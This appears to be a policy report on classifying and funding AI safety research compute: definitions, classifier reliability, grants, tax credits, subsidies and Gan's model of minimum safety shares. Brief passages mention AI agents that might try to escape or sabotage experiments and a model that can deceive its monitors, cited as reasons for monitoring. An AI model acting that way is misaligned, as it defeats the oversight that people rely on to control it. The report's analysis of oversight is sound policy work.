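Misuse classifiers have no obvious direct effect on what the underlying model can do, and they protect the public from users who want help with a weapon. However, a developer may need them to sell a powerful model, and would then pay for them even if no rule required it. Dean and Larsen put running classifiers in its own category, outside R&D. Developing a new classifier is research, and a developer could also use the classifier to filter data for its next model. Dean and Larsen count filtering data as a central case of capabilities work, though removing instructions for making weapons would normally make a model less capable.

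Monitoring raises a different problem because the amount needed depends on how much other work there is to watch. If a developer doubles the work that coding agents do on its next model, monitoring the agents takes about twice as much compute. A rule that counted monitoring as safety research would then credit the developer with more safety research because it had expanded its capabilities research.

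Monitoring is still worth the compute, since it may catch an agent that is trying to escape or sabotage an experiment. As a side effect, records of agents' mistakes could help the developer train more reliable agents. A separate minimum for monitoring, based on how much work needs watching, would avoid the problem with credit. Research on better monitors could still count towards the safety share.

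Information security is hard to classify because it serves both safety and the company's commercial interests. It keeps dangerous models away from thieves, and the AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from being able to withstand attacks by governments. But it also protects trade secrets, so the company has a reason to pay for it anyway. Most security work needs skilled staff and careful procedures more than chips. Westover and Sheffield treat activities that use little compute as negligible for their purposes, so a reviewer usually needn't spend long classifying a security project that takes 0.1% of the total compute. An exception would be training AI agents to find software flaws, which takes more compute and also teaches them skills useful for attacks.

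### Automated safety research

AI agents that do safety research may soon use much of the field's compute, and they are the hardest case to classify. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* argues that the order in which companies automate different areas of AI research will matter a great deal. Agents could speed up safety research, but they could also produce a decade's worth of capability gains in a year. This is a strong reason to give agents compute for safety problems early. The objection is that a company that builds better agents for alignment research also gets better agents for capabilities research.

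One way to separate safety work from capabilities work is to ask what the compute changed. If a developer runs its existing agents on a safety problem, the agents don't improve. If it trains those agents to plan experiments better, nearly every research team in the company can benefit, so the training is capabilities work even if the exercises concern alignment.

Whether a project counts as safety or capabilities work also depends on the methods the agents discover. The best method from Anthropic's April 2026 study is for training a strong model on unreliable labels, which could also save a developer the cost of accurate ones. Both this study and the August study aimed at alignment, but the case for counting the August methods as non-capabilities work is stronger because they made models slightly worse at following instructions.

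The next table shows how these cases look under different definitions. It uses the topic list of the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a group at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that tracks published research. The placements are judgments based on ETO's definition, since ETO doesn't name all of these cases.

| Kind of work | Aim | Subject, on ETO's list | Effect on capabilities |
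|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training | Obedient models and useful products | Included, as alignment | Large |
| Interpretability | Understanding models, finding hidden faults | Included, as explainability | Usually small, sometimes guides new designs |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Learning which safeguards a model needs | Probably included, as testing | None, unless the developer keeps retrained models or reuses the tasks |
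| Misuse classifiers | Blocking dangerous requests | Probably included, as control | Little, unless used to improve training data |
| Monitoring | Catching harmful behaviour by agents | Included | Little, unless the records train better agents |
| Information security | Preventing theft of models and secrets | Theft not named | Little, unless agents learn to find flaws |
| Automated safety research | Faster progress on safety problems | Depends on the problem | Ranges from none to large |

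No row has the same clear answer in every column. Preference training has the strongest case for being safety work when judged by subject, but the weakest when judged by effect. For four of the other rows, the effect depends on how the developer uses the results, which a reviewer can't learn from a project's title.

### One portfolio under several definitions

The table shows how much of a hypothetical developer's R&D compute for one quarter, 100 units in total, counts as safety work under three rules. The first rule accepts any project that aims to reduce harm. The second accepts only projects in the fields on the short list from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*: alignment, interpretability, and testing and evaluation. The third accepts only projects that aim to reduce harm and don't advance capabilities.

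| Project | Units used | Counted by aim | Counted by field | Counted by effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the next model | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Experiments on algorithms and data | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preference training | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Automated alignment research | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Monitoring internal agents | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Interpretability | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Tests for deception | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
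| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Developing misuse classifiers | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Information security | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **100** | **28** | **21** | **14** |

The last column assumes that the automated research produced a method that also improves coding, and that 1 unit of interpretability went to diagnosing problems in the main training run. If the rule also excluded monitoring and security because they are operations rather than research, the safety share would fall from 14 to 9 percent. If it covered only the risk that a model pursues harmful aims of its own, it would also exclude the evaluations and misuse classifiers, leaving 5 percent. The developer could therefore report a safety share anywhere from 5 to 28 percent for the same work, depending on the rule.

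This developer would already meet a 10 percent minimum if safety work were defined by aim, field or effect. It would need 1 more unit if the rule excluded operations, and would have to double its safety research under the narrowest definition. The definition also affects which projects the developer would expand. If it moved 8 units from experiments on algorithms to preference training, its safety share would rise to 36 percent by aim and 29 percent by field, but stay at 14 percent by effect.

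Counting by effect also has a weakness, since it treats a project with a tiny spillover the same as one with a huge spillover. A more precise approach would estimate how much capabilities research each project replaces. When the AI Futures Project modelled a policy that reserves 25 percent of compute for safety research, it assumed that this research would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent used for capabilities R&D. The actual rate probably differs a great deal between interpretability and preference training.

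If that rate applied to the invented portfolio, the 28 units that aim to reduce harm would advance capabilities as much as 5.6 units of capabilities research, a small addition to the 72 units the developer already uses for capabilities. But under the AI Futures Project's policy, only 5 percent of compute would remain for capabilities R&D, so the same rate of spillover would double the amount effectively going to it. Accurate classification therefore matters more under stricter rules.

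### How reliably people and software sort research

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) has sorted published research on a large scale. It defines AI safety research as work focused on making AI systems perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects in real-world conditions. The definition is deliberately broad, but it excludes general improvements in accuracy or efficiency, even though accuracy can make a system more robust. Papers that rely on benchmark gains to show their value are less likely to qualify, and reviewers should assume that a paper doesn't qualify if its argument is unclear. Like Westover and Sheffield, ETO prefers to leave doubtful cases out of the safety category.

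CSET staff first labelled a set of papers by hand and refined the definition over several rounds. The team then wrote simple rules to predict these labels from keywords and other clues, such as the year of publication. It kept the rules for which at least 74 percent of the papers they selected matched the staff's labels. The team used these rules to label a much larger set of papers, then trained a classifier on that set. After checking the classifier on separate papers, the team ran it on all the English-language AI articles in its database.

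The 74 percent is the minimum for each rule and doesn't measure the accuracy of the finished classifier. A classifier that learns from many imperfect rules can be more accurate than any one of them, or it can repeat their shared mistakes. The figure also doesn't measure how many safety papers the rules missed. ETO advises readers to treat its totals as estimates because the field has no objective definition.

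Sorting a developer's computing jobs would be harder in some ways than sorting papers. Researchers generally had no reason to fool ETO's classifier, but a company with a quota would. Errors also matter more when projects differ in size. Suppose a classifier labels 100 projects as safety work and gets 74 right. If each correctly labeled project used 1 unit of compute and each mislabeled one used 10, only 74 of the 334 units, or 22 percent, went to safety. A regulator should therefore measure accuracy by compute and have people review the largest projects.

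People may also disagree with one another. To find out how much, a regulator could ask two experts to classify the same projects independently. Suppose each expert labels 10 of 100 projects as safety work, but only 5 projects get that label from both. They also agree on 85 capabilities projects, so their overall agreement is 90 percent. That is only 8 percentage points higher than the agreement expected if each had assigned the safety label to 10 projects at random, which is 82 percent.

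Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Of the projects that each expert calls safety research, the other agrees on half. That is poor agreement for a rule whose penalties depend on this category. A trial like this would test Westover and Sheffield's requirement that experts largely agree, and it would cost little compared with the compute at stake.

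Dean and Larsen argue that robust auditing could limit the error in a disclosure to about 6 percent, even if companies were under strong pressure to cheat. Nobody has tested this estimate on a real developer. If the figure means 6 percent of all compute, the error would be small enough to check a large cut in capabilities research, but larger than the entire 4 percent that goes to non-capabilities R&D in their example. A company could then double its safety research, or stop it altogether, and the change would be within the margin of error.

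They also want each disclosure to describe a random sample of non-capabilities projects, perhaps 30, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. Outside experts could then judge the sorting. If misclassified projects made up 10 percent of the non-capabilities compute, 30 independent draws would have about a 96 percent chance of including at least one. At 2 percent, the chance would fall to about 45 percent. Including one would help only if its description was detailed enough for experts to recognise the mistake.

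### Who bears the cost of a mistake

When capabilities work passes as safety work, the developer can keep improving its models while appearing to comply. The public bears the additional risk, and competitors that classify their work honestly fall behind. If a government or foundation paid for the compute, it has subsidised the capabilities research it hoped safety work would outpace.

When a reviewer refuses to count a real safety project as safety work, the effect depends on the kind of rule. Under a minimum share, the developer can continue the project but must fund other work to meet its target. Under a limit on capabilities compute, the project has to compete with model training for that compute. In Dean and Larsen's example, pacing reduces the compute for capabilities from 66 to 20 percent of the total. An interpretability project that needs 3 percent of the total would take up less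 than a twentieth of the larger allowance but nearly a sixth of the smaller one. Executives would have a strong reason to cancel it, and cancelling it would hurt everyone who might have benefited from its findings.

Counting doubtful projects as capabilities work therefore makes sense for a limit on large developers, where one wrongly exempted project could use thousands of chips. It makes less sense for a small grant to a university group. The group may have no other source of compute, so a wrong refusal could end the project, while a wrong approval would add very little to global AI progress.

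A policy could account for this by setting stricter standards for projects that use more compute. Small projects would count as safety work if they had a credible plan, while large ones would also need evidence that they don't substantially advance capabilities. The threshold between them should apply to the total compute of all related jobs, because a developer could otherwise split one large training experiment into hundreds of small ones.

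## Choosing how to provide the compute, and predicting how developers respond

After a government or foundation decides which projects count as safety research, it has to choose how to get more compute to them. Each of the main methods changes developers' costs differently and gives developers a different way to benefit without doing more safety research.

| Instrument | Who pays | Response that would weaken it |
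|---|---|---|
| Compute grants to outside researchers | Governments, donors or companies | Developers drop work that outsiders now do for them |
| Cheaper compute for developers judged safety-minded | Governments or cloud providers | Developers spend the saving on capabilities research |
| Tax credits for safety research | Taxpayers | Developers claim for research they would have done anyway |
| Legal minimum share | The developer | Developers fill the share with the cheapest work that qualifies |
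| Incentives triggered by a risk threshold | Mostly governments | Developers dispute whether they have crossed the threshold |

### How a grant can leave safety research unchanged

Suppose a developer uses 60 units of compute for safety research, and a government grants it 40 more that it may use only for safety. The developer can then move some of its original 60 units to the team improving its models. Additionality is the increase in compute used for safety research divided by the size of the grant.

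| Own compute withdrawn | Total safety research | Gain for capabilities research | Additionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| 20 | 80 | 20 | 50% |
| 40 | 60 | 40 | 0% |

A developer that was already content with its split would end up close to the last row. Suppose it has 1,000 units of research compute and uses 6 percent of them for safety. Because the 40-unit grant is smaller than its existing safety compute, it can rearrange its projects until the restriction makes no difference, and use the grant as it likes. If it still wants 6 percent for safety, it will use 62.4 of its 1,040 units that way. The grant will have added 2.4 units of safety research, an additionality of 6 percent.

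A narrower grant is harder to offset. If the developer uses only 5 units of compute to study agents that hide their aims, and the government gives it 40 units for that topic alone, the developer can withdraw at most 5 units of its own from the topic. It could still cut other safety projects, so the government also needs to see the developer's total safety compute.

A maintenance-of-effort rule, which requires the developer to keep up its prior use of safety compute, closes this gap more directly. The developer has to keep using 60 units of its own, and the grant brings the total to 100. But last year's use is a poor baseline for a company that is growing fast. If the developer had planned to raise its safety compute to 90 units anyway, it can cancel the increase and still reach 100 with the grant, so only 10 of the 40 granted units are additional. A baseline set as a share of research compute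 would work better. If research compute grows from 1,000 to 1,500 units, a 6 percent baseline rises from 60 to 90, and the grant brings the total to 130.

### Do developers already do as much safety work as pays?

According to one 2026 argument, this kind of offsetting is normal. Safety work has commercial value because it protects a company's reputation and helps it avoid lawsuits and regulation. A profit-seeking developer will therefore fund safety until another dollar spent there brings in as much as another dollar spent on capabilities. If outsiders do some of that work for free, the next dollar of safety spending is worth less to the company, so it moves money to capabilities until the returns are equal again.

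The second part of the argument is that visible failures, such as the Hugging Face breach, worry companies, governments and the public, who respond with more safety effort. As that effort prevents further failures, worry fades and effort falls again. Outside funding that prevents visible failures may therefore replace effort that the failures would have prompted. On this view, funders should prefer work that companies have little commercial reason to do, such as ambitious alignment research or tools for verifying a treaty.

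The first part is persuasive for work close to a product. A university team that reduces rude or invented answers in chatbots is probably doing work the developer would otherwise pay for. This part is much weaker for dangers that customers don't notice, because a company that does almost none of this work has little to cut. Developers may also have motives besides profit, and staff who care about the risks may do the same work more thoroughly than commercial pressure requires.

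The argument also assumes that companies judge their own interests correctly, which thezvi doubted before the breach. A developer that underinvests even by its own standards could accept outside help without reducing its own effort. Some outside work increases that effort. For example, when an independent group shows that a model can deceive its monitors, the company has a public reason to fix a new problem.

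The thermostat argument is more doubtful as a guide to funding. It holds only if the next failure is large enough to alarm people but small enough to contain, and if governments respond well. A funder that held back useful safety work in the hope of such a failure would be taking a large risk with other people's safety. A funder would do better to ask what the developer would have done without the money.

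### Grants to researchers outside the companies

Most university researchers have little compute of their own to withdraw if they receive a grant. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers in which a typical respondent could use about four GPUs (the chips used for most AI work) at a time, and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. A grant to such a group will mostly support experiments that it could not have run before, although a developer may still drop a project that the group takes on.

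#### The US national resource

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) has given American researchers access to chips, data and models since January 2024. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) leads it, and federal agencies and companies contribute most of its resources. NSF says NAIRR has supported more than 800 research projects.

NAIRR began as a pilot, and in June 2025 it was neither fully authorised nor fully funded, according to *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025). The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, and NSF is now turning it into a permanent programme (GovExec, 2026). NSF has awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). The award pays for a national portal, user support, training and coordination,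 so it isn't $35 million of compute.

The largest corporate pledges of compute with a stated dollar value were $24 million from Nvidia and $20 million in credits from Microsoft. Together they equal about an eighth of the roughly $360 million that Anthropic's safety research may have used in the first half of 2026, and NAIRR also has to serve medicine, climate science and every other field. Demand far exceeds these pledges. *One Year In*, by OpenMined, a partner in the programme, puts requests in the programme's first year at nearly 100 million GPU-hours, enough to keep about 11,400 chips running continuously for a year.

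Safety is a small part of NAIRR. One of the program's four goals is to advance "AI interpretability, security and trust", and NSF lists a pledge from OpenAI of up to $1 million in model credits for research on safety, evaluations and effects on society. Anthropic pledged access to Claude for ten researchers working on climate change. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* describes a project in which doctoral students at the University of Utah test whether compressed language models are still reliable and trustworthy, which would count as safety research under a broad definition. But NSF's totals count projects and people, and don't separate out safety research or measure what it found. NAIRR therefore shows that researchers want public compute and that a government can distribute it, but not how much safety progress results.

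#### California and the United Kingdom

CalCompute, California's planned public computing resource, is at a much earlier stage and has no research output to judge. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, called for a framework for CalCompute, but the project was left out of the state budget in May 2026. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026) reports that an independent group then formed the planned research consortium itself, with the approval of the state's Government Operations Agency. The consortium is due to report by 1 January on what computing capacity California has and who needs more.

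The agency's own proposal, published on 16 November, is closer to a safety programme. It would make CalCompute a publicly owned resource on which independent researchers could test advanced AI systems and evaluate safety measures. A surcharge on the fees developers pay to independent verification organisations would fund it. This would avoid drawing on the general budget, but income would depend on how much verification developers buy. The consortium's director, Daniel Romo, supports the plan but calls safety oversight a small part of what communities need from public computing, so safety researchers may have to compete with many other users.

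The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is aimed much more directly at safety. It launched in July 2025 with about £15 million from the British government and its partners, and offers cash grants for alignment research along with access to cloud computing. Because it offers both, it will be hard to tell what the compute alone achieved.

#### Cash, chips or credits

Combining cash with compute helps groups that lack staff as well as chips. Sastry and colleagues note that many economists prefer giving cash to giving goods, because recipients usually know best what they lack. A university group short of staff could use cash to hire a researcher, but couldn't use 10,000 spare chip-hours. Giving compute directly makes the most sense when a group can't buy enough chips at a price it can afford, or when the funder wants to make sure its money is spent on compute. Sastry and colleagues also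 want oversight of subsidised compute, because academic and nonprofit researchers can run dangerous experiments too.

AI companies run their own grant programmes, and *After the Award* (2026) covers several, including OpenAI's Researcher Access Program and Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program. Credits for using a company's models cost the company little and are enough for many behavioural tests. They don't let a researcher retrain the model or inspect its internal activity unless the company grants that access too. Researchers who depend on these credits may also hesitate to publish results that embarrass the company, which is a good reason to have public programmes as well.

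### Tax credits and last year's baseline

A tax credit reaches developers that would never apply for a grant, and lets them choose the projects. In 2025, ARI proposed a 25 percent credit with a maintenance-of-effort clause, which would require a company's qualifying investment to exceed the previous year's. The credit would expire after ten years so that lawmakers could review whether it had worked.

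The memo does not specify whether the credit would apply to all qualifying investment or only to the increase. Suppose a developer raises its safety spending from $100 million to $110 million. A credit on the full amount would pay it $27.5 million, nearly three times what it added. A credit on the increase alone would pay $2.5 million. That is much better value for taxpayers, but it may be too little to change the developer's plans.

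Comparing each year with the last also rewards uneven spending. A developer that spends $125 million every year never exceeds its baseline and gets no credit. If it alternated between $100 million and $150 million, it would spend the same on average, but a credit on the increase would pay it $12.5 million every second year. Setting the baseline as an average of several earlier years, adjusted for the growth of the developer's total research, would make this less profitable.

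Studies of ordinary research tax credits suggest that companies respond, but slowly. *Do R&D Tax Credits Work?* (Bloom, Griffith and Van Reenen, 2002) compared nine rich countries between 1979 and 1997. A 10 percent fall in the cost of research raised the amount of research by about 1 percent in the short run and about 10 percent in the long run. The short-run figure matters more if dangerous capabilities may be only a few years away.

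Reported research can also rise faster than real research. Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and Xu (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied tax cuts for firms whose research spending passed a threshold. Reported research spending rose sharply and the firms became more productive, but part of the reported increase was administrative spending they had relabelled as research. A credit for safety research alone would be easier to exploit, because a developer's other research resembles safety research much more closely than administrative costs resemble research.

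### What cheaper compute does in a race

A government could also make compute cheaper for selected developers, through subsidies or discounted access to public machines. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model how competing developers would react. Each developer in the model buys compute at a price r and divides it between performance and safety. All of them choose at the same time. Xp is the compute a developer uses for performance and Xs the compute it uses for safety, and they produce:

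performance: p = B · Xp^β

safety: s = A · Xs^α · p^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, and α and β measure how strongly results grow with compute. Safety, s, is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so s = 9 means a nine in ten chance of avoiding one. The exponent θ (theta) measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. When θ = 0, performance has no effect on safety, and when θ = 1, doubling performance halves s.

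A developer's chance of winning the race, w, is its share of everyone's total performance. The winner receives a prize worth 1, but only if no disaster happens. If one does, every developer loses d. In the main version of the model any developer can cause a disaster, and Q is the probability that none of them does. Each developer chooses Xp and Xs to maximise:

u = Q · w − (1 − Q) · d − r · (Xp + Xs)

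A developer is more likely to win if it improves performance, and more safety raises the chance that there is a prize to win. A developer that spends heavily on safety also protects its competitors, but bears the whole cost alone. Jensen and colleagues computed the outcome by letting each developer respond to the others' choices until none wanted to change.

#### Cheaper compute for everyone

When developers are identical and pay the same price, cheaper compute makes disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β, and less likely if it is smaller. In an example with α = β = 0.5, the threshold is θ = 1, and two developers each start with a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster, for a joint chance of 81 percent. Both then use four times as much compute, divided as before. If θ is 0.5, each developer's chance rises to about 93 percent and the joint chance to 86 percent. If θ is 2, each falls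 to about 82 percent and the joint chance to 67 percent. Nobody knows the real value of θ, and it may change as models become more capable.

#### Cheaper compute for one developer

In the model, subsidising the more safety-conscious developer can make disaster more likely, because that developer becomes a stronger competitor and its rival may cut corners to keep up. Suppose the cautious developer has a 95 percent chance of avoiding disaster and its rival has an 80 percent chance, so the chance that both avoid it is 76 percent. A subsidy to the cautious developer might raise its chance to 97 percent but lower the rival's to 75, for a joint chance of about 73 percent. The same subsidy to the rival would relieve some of the pressure on it. If the rival's chance rose to 85 percent and the cautious developer's fell only to 94, the joint chance would be about 80 percent.

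These percentages are invented, but Jensen and colleagues describe the same mechanism. The better recipient depends on what makes a developer "safety-conscious" and on who can cause a disaster. The table gives their main results for a modest subsidy.

| Situation | Better recipient |
|---|---|
| The rival believes safety is almost free, and only the winner can cause a disaster | The cautious developer |
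| The two differ only moderately about how hard safety is | Sometimes the rival |
| The cautious developer expects to lose more in a disaster, any developer can cause one, and θ is low | The rival |
| The same, but θ is high | Depends on the other values |
| One developer gets more performance from its compute, any developer can cause a disaster, and θ is low | The less productive developer |
| The same, but θ is high | The more productive developer |

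In the last row, giving no subsidy can be better still. But if a very large subsidy makes compute so cheap for one developer that nobody can compete with it, that developer no longer needs to hurry and can put a great deal of effort into safety, so the probability of disaster falls towards zero. This assumes that the developer wants only to win. If it also values reaching advanced AI sooner, it may keep rushing even without a competitor. Such a policy would also create a monopoly, whose dangers the model leaves out.

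The model gives good reason to distrust simple advice about helping the careful company, but it is a weak basis for choosing who should receive compute. It has one input and one round of decisions, and developers can't enter or leave the race. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims at many combinations of values but did not prove them in general.

The subsidy in the model also has no conditions, so developers can use the cheap compute for anything. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the paper, Jensen writes that changing prices alone doesn't look especially promising, and that a discount for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work much better. Jensen and colleagues also cite a 2021 model by Han and colleagues in which taxes on unsafe development and subsidies for safe development could both reduce risk, but only the taxes could lead to overregulation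 and hold back innovation too much.

### Rewarding developers judged to be safe

If a discount depends on an audit of the developer's reported safety share, relabelling other work as safety research becomes very profitable. A 10 percent discount on Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 would have been worth about $895 million, more than twice the estimated cost of its safety research. A company like the one with the invented portfolio, whose safety share could be anywhere from 5 to 28 percent depending on the rule, would spend far less on arguing for a generous rule than on running more experiments.

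Judging developers by reputation or written policies has similar problems. A developer can improve its policies without moving any chips to safety research, and officials may find it awkward to withdraw a favourable judgment from a company they have publicly praised. Companies would also spend money lobbying to be judged safe.

The largest developers would gain most, because a discount grows with the amount of compute while the cost of qualifying is partly fixed. Suppose that an audit and the paperwork cost $5 million. A 10 percent discount is worth $2 million to a start-up that buys $20 million of compute a year, so the start-up wouldn't apply. A company that buys $10 billion would receive $1 billion. Established developers also have safety teams and a safety record, which new companies lack however careful they are. By the logic of Jensen's model, the start-ups might then neglect safety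 to keep up.

Jensen and colleagues use no data from real developers, and ARI predicts benefits in its memo without measuring any, so neither provides direct evidence that rewarding developers for safety makes them do more safety research. The studies of ordinary research tax credits are indirect evidence that a well-designed reward could have some effect.

Paying for specific work avoids much of the problem. A government could buy a defined result, such as a test of whether a monitoring method still works on a developer's largest model, and pay after an outside expert has checked it. Small companies and universities could compete for the same contracts. The developer might have done the work anyway, but the government would at least know what it had bought and could require publication.

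### Minimum shares and incentives that wait for a threshold

A legal minimum share puts the cost on developers instead of taxpayers. A company that already exceeds the minimum doesn't have to change anything, and might even cut its safety research to that level. A company below it has to run more safety research, relabel other work or reduce its total compute. Because the rule applies to every developer, none of them falls behind the others by complying, which is an advantage over a subsidy to one competitor. The rule also works well with grants if only a developer's own compute counts towards the minimum, because the developer then can't use granted chips to replace that compute.

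A minimum share can also waste compute, because a developer with too few promising projects may run large experiments of little value just to meet it.

IFP would rather not impose such a burden before it is clearly needed. Its August 2026 proposal would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, write guidelines with the companies and outside experts. The guidelines would set risk thresholds for automated AI research and describe how to divide resources between capabilities research and work on monitoring, control and alignment. If a threshold were crossed, officials would consider moving resources out of that research, under plans that also keep the companies commercially viable. IFP doesn't ask anyone to commit to particular guidelines now. It thinks most of the value comes from planning for rapid progress before it happens.

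Waiting for a threshold avoids slowing useful research if the danger never appears, but it gives safety teams less time to prepare experiments that could use a sudden increase in compute. IFP wants CAISI to be able to sign contracts with developers straight away, including compute subsidies for alignment teams, which would partly address this problem.

Those subsidies would be small at first. IFP wants CAISI to have at least $84 million a year for all its work, though it expects that managing a response to automated research would take much more. At its estimated rate for the first half of 2026, Anthropic's safety research alone would use about $720 million of compute a year. The whole $84 million would cover less than an eighth of that, so CAISI's subsidies would do the most good on topics that developers currently neglect.

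Companies would know the threshold in advance and would hold most of the evidence on whether they had crossed it. A developer that would lose research compute by crossing it might split an automated project into smaller ones or overstate human involvement. Generous subsidies for crossing would instead give a developer near the threshold a reason to cross it. The subsidies should therefore depend on how much compute a developer moves out of the risky research, measured against what it was using well before it reached the threshold.

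## Setting the size of the safety share and deciding who gives it up

A developer that raises safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its compute must take the additional 20 percentage points from serving customers, from capabilities research, or from both. Published proposals for a minimum share contain little explanation of how the numbers were chosen. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) offers an economic model of who should give up the compute and when.

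### The numbers proposed so far

The oldest figure is one third of AI R&D budgets. Gan cites a 2024 article in *Science* in which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues argue that safety and ethical use should receive at least that much. This share covers salaries as well as chips, and "ethical use" includes work that a narrow definition of safety research would leave out.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project suggested that developers use at least 70 percent of their compute for external inference and at least 25 percent for safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for capabilities research. The large inference share lets companies keep earning revenue while their research slows. Either minimum alone could limit the pace of AI development if set high enough, but the group recommends both to balance feasibility and safety.

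The safety minimum would start at about 5 percent, so that little harm would follow even if companies effectively spent it all on capabilities. Regulators would raise it once the arrangement, which includes publishing the research, was advancing safety without advancing capabilities too much. A proposal posted on an online forum in November 2026 also names 25 percent, but requires developers to reach that share before their models pass a set capability level. This avoids having to guess a date, which is useful because the AI Futures Project's own staff give median dates from 2027 to 2030 for an AI that fully automates software engineering.

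These figures are shares of different totals. The next table converts them to a common total, treating the third as if it applied to compute. The two middle rows use an assumed R&D share of 55 percent of all compute.

| Figure | Safety share of R&D compute | Safety share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's estimate for July 2026 | 6% | about 4% |
| AI Futures Project, starting level | about 9% | 5% |
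| Bengio and colleagues | 33% | about 18% |
| AI Futures Project, full level | 83% | 25% |

A quarter is much more demanding here than a third, because it must come from the 30 percent of compute left for research of any kind. The AI Futures Project offers the 70 percent for non-research uses and the 25 percent for safety as examples, and would adjust both as regulators measured how fast capabilities were advancing.

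### How Gan's model works

Gan follows one developer through a takeoff period. It begins with the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, and ends with an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Without regulation this takes 18 months. The developer divides its compute between three uses:

x + s + i = 1

Here x is the share for capabilities research, s the share for safety research and i the share for customers. Gan assumes they start at 50, 5 and 45 percent. Total compute, K, doubles every six months, so a constant share provides more compute each month.

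Capability, F, rises from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end:

growth of F = φ(F) · (x · K)^ε

The term φ(F) is the research productivity of the developer's current model, which increases tenfold over the period because better models do research faster. The exponent ε measures how strongly progress responds to compute. Gan sets it at 1/2, so halving the research share slows progress by 29 percent. The takeoff period then lasts 22.1 months, a delay of 4.1 months. If compute were not growing, the delay would be 7.5 months, so compute growth offsets nearly half of it.

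Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S:

growth of S = σ · (½ + ½ · √(s / 0.05))

At the starting split, half of this learning, such as what a company learns by studying the models it already runs, needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so raising that share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by about a fifth. The value of σ sets how productive safety research is.

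Safety knowledge lowers the hazard, which is the chance per month of a catastrophe if none has happened yet:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) · growth of F] · e^(−S)

A catastrophe here means a permanent loss of human control over AI. The term h(F) is the risk of having a model of capability F in use for a month. The term k(F) is the risk of each step up in capability, however long the step takes. Gan assumes that at full speed the two contribute equally and that three quarters of the hazard comes in the second half of capability development. Adding 0.69 to S halves all later hazard. If H is the total hazard over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so an H of 1.39 means a 75 percent chance.

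A regulator chooses the shares that minimize H without delaying any capability level by more than 12 months or costing customers more than a fixed amount of services. In the main example, the limit on lost services is 11.5 percent of what customers would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. Customers' compute has diminishing returns in the model, so cutting their share from 45 to 35.2 percent removes more than a fifth of their compute but only 11.5 percent of the value they get from it, because √(35.2/45) is about 0.885.

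That cut uses up the whole budget and raises the safety share from 5 to 14.8 percent. Safety researchers then have almost three times as much compute but learn only 36 percent faster. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.7 percent.

### Taking the compute from customers or from research

A chip-hour moved to safety research adds the same knowledge wherever it comes from, but the side effects differ. If it comes from the compute used to serve customers, new capabilities still arrive on time, but customers have fewer services in the meantime.

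If the compute for safety comes from capabilities research, progress slows. Safety researchers then have more time to learn before models reach each dangerous level, but the developer also spends longer at each level, exposed to whatever risk its current models pose. Customers keep their compute but wait longer for better models and for the end of the takeoff period, when capabilities research no longer needs its chips.

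At the 14.8 percent safety share, each point taken from research delays the end of the period by about three days. Each such point removes 25 percent more hazard than a point taken from customers, because the extra time for learning outweighs the longer exposure. With the hazard functions unchanged, this advantage disappears if safety research is less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes.

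Whether the extra hazard reduction is worth the delay depends on how many of the freed chips can serve customers afterwards. The table shows the hazard reduction per unit of services lost in two extreme cases.

| After the takeoff period | Customer share | Reduction if customers pay | Reduction if research pays | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers can use all the freed chips | 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 | Customers |
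| Customers can use none of them | 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 | Capabilities research |

The break-even point is a customer share of 63.5 percent after the takeoff period. If customers will receive more than that, finishing late would hurt them more than giving up some services now. Below that share, delay hurts them little, and research should contribute too. The 63.5 percent is therefore a threshold to compare with a forecast of the customer share, and it doesn't determine how much compute a law should reserve for customers or for safety.

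The answer can change under plausible assumptions. If the developer starts with more than 64 percent of its compute in capabilities research, cutting research does less damage than cutting customers' compute, even when customers can use all the freed chips. If it starts with less than 42 percent in research, cutting customers' compute does less damage, even when customers can use none of the freed chips. A larger service budget also shifts the burden towards research, because each further cut hurts customers more. Above a budget of about 30 percent, cutting research does less damage whether customers can use all the freed chips or none.

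The result depends even more on how quickly additional services lose value. Gan models these diminishing returns with a square root. With a fourth root, under which additional services lose value faster, the break-even customer share rises to 240 percent. Since the customer share can't exceed 100 percent, taking compute from research would then always lose less value than taking it from customers. Nobody has measured which curve is right for a period in which AI might transform the economy.

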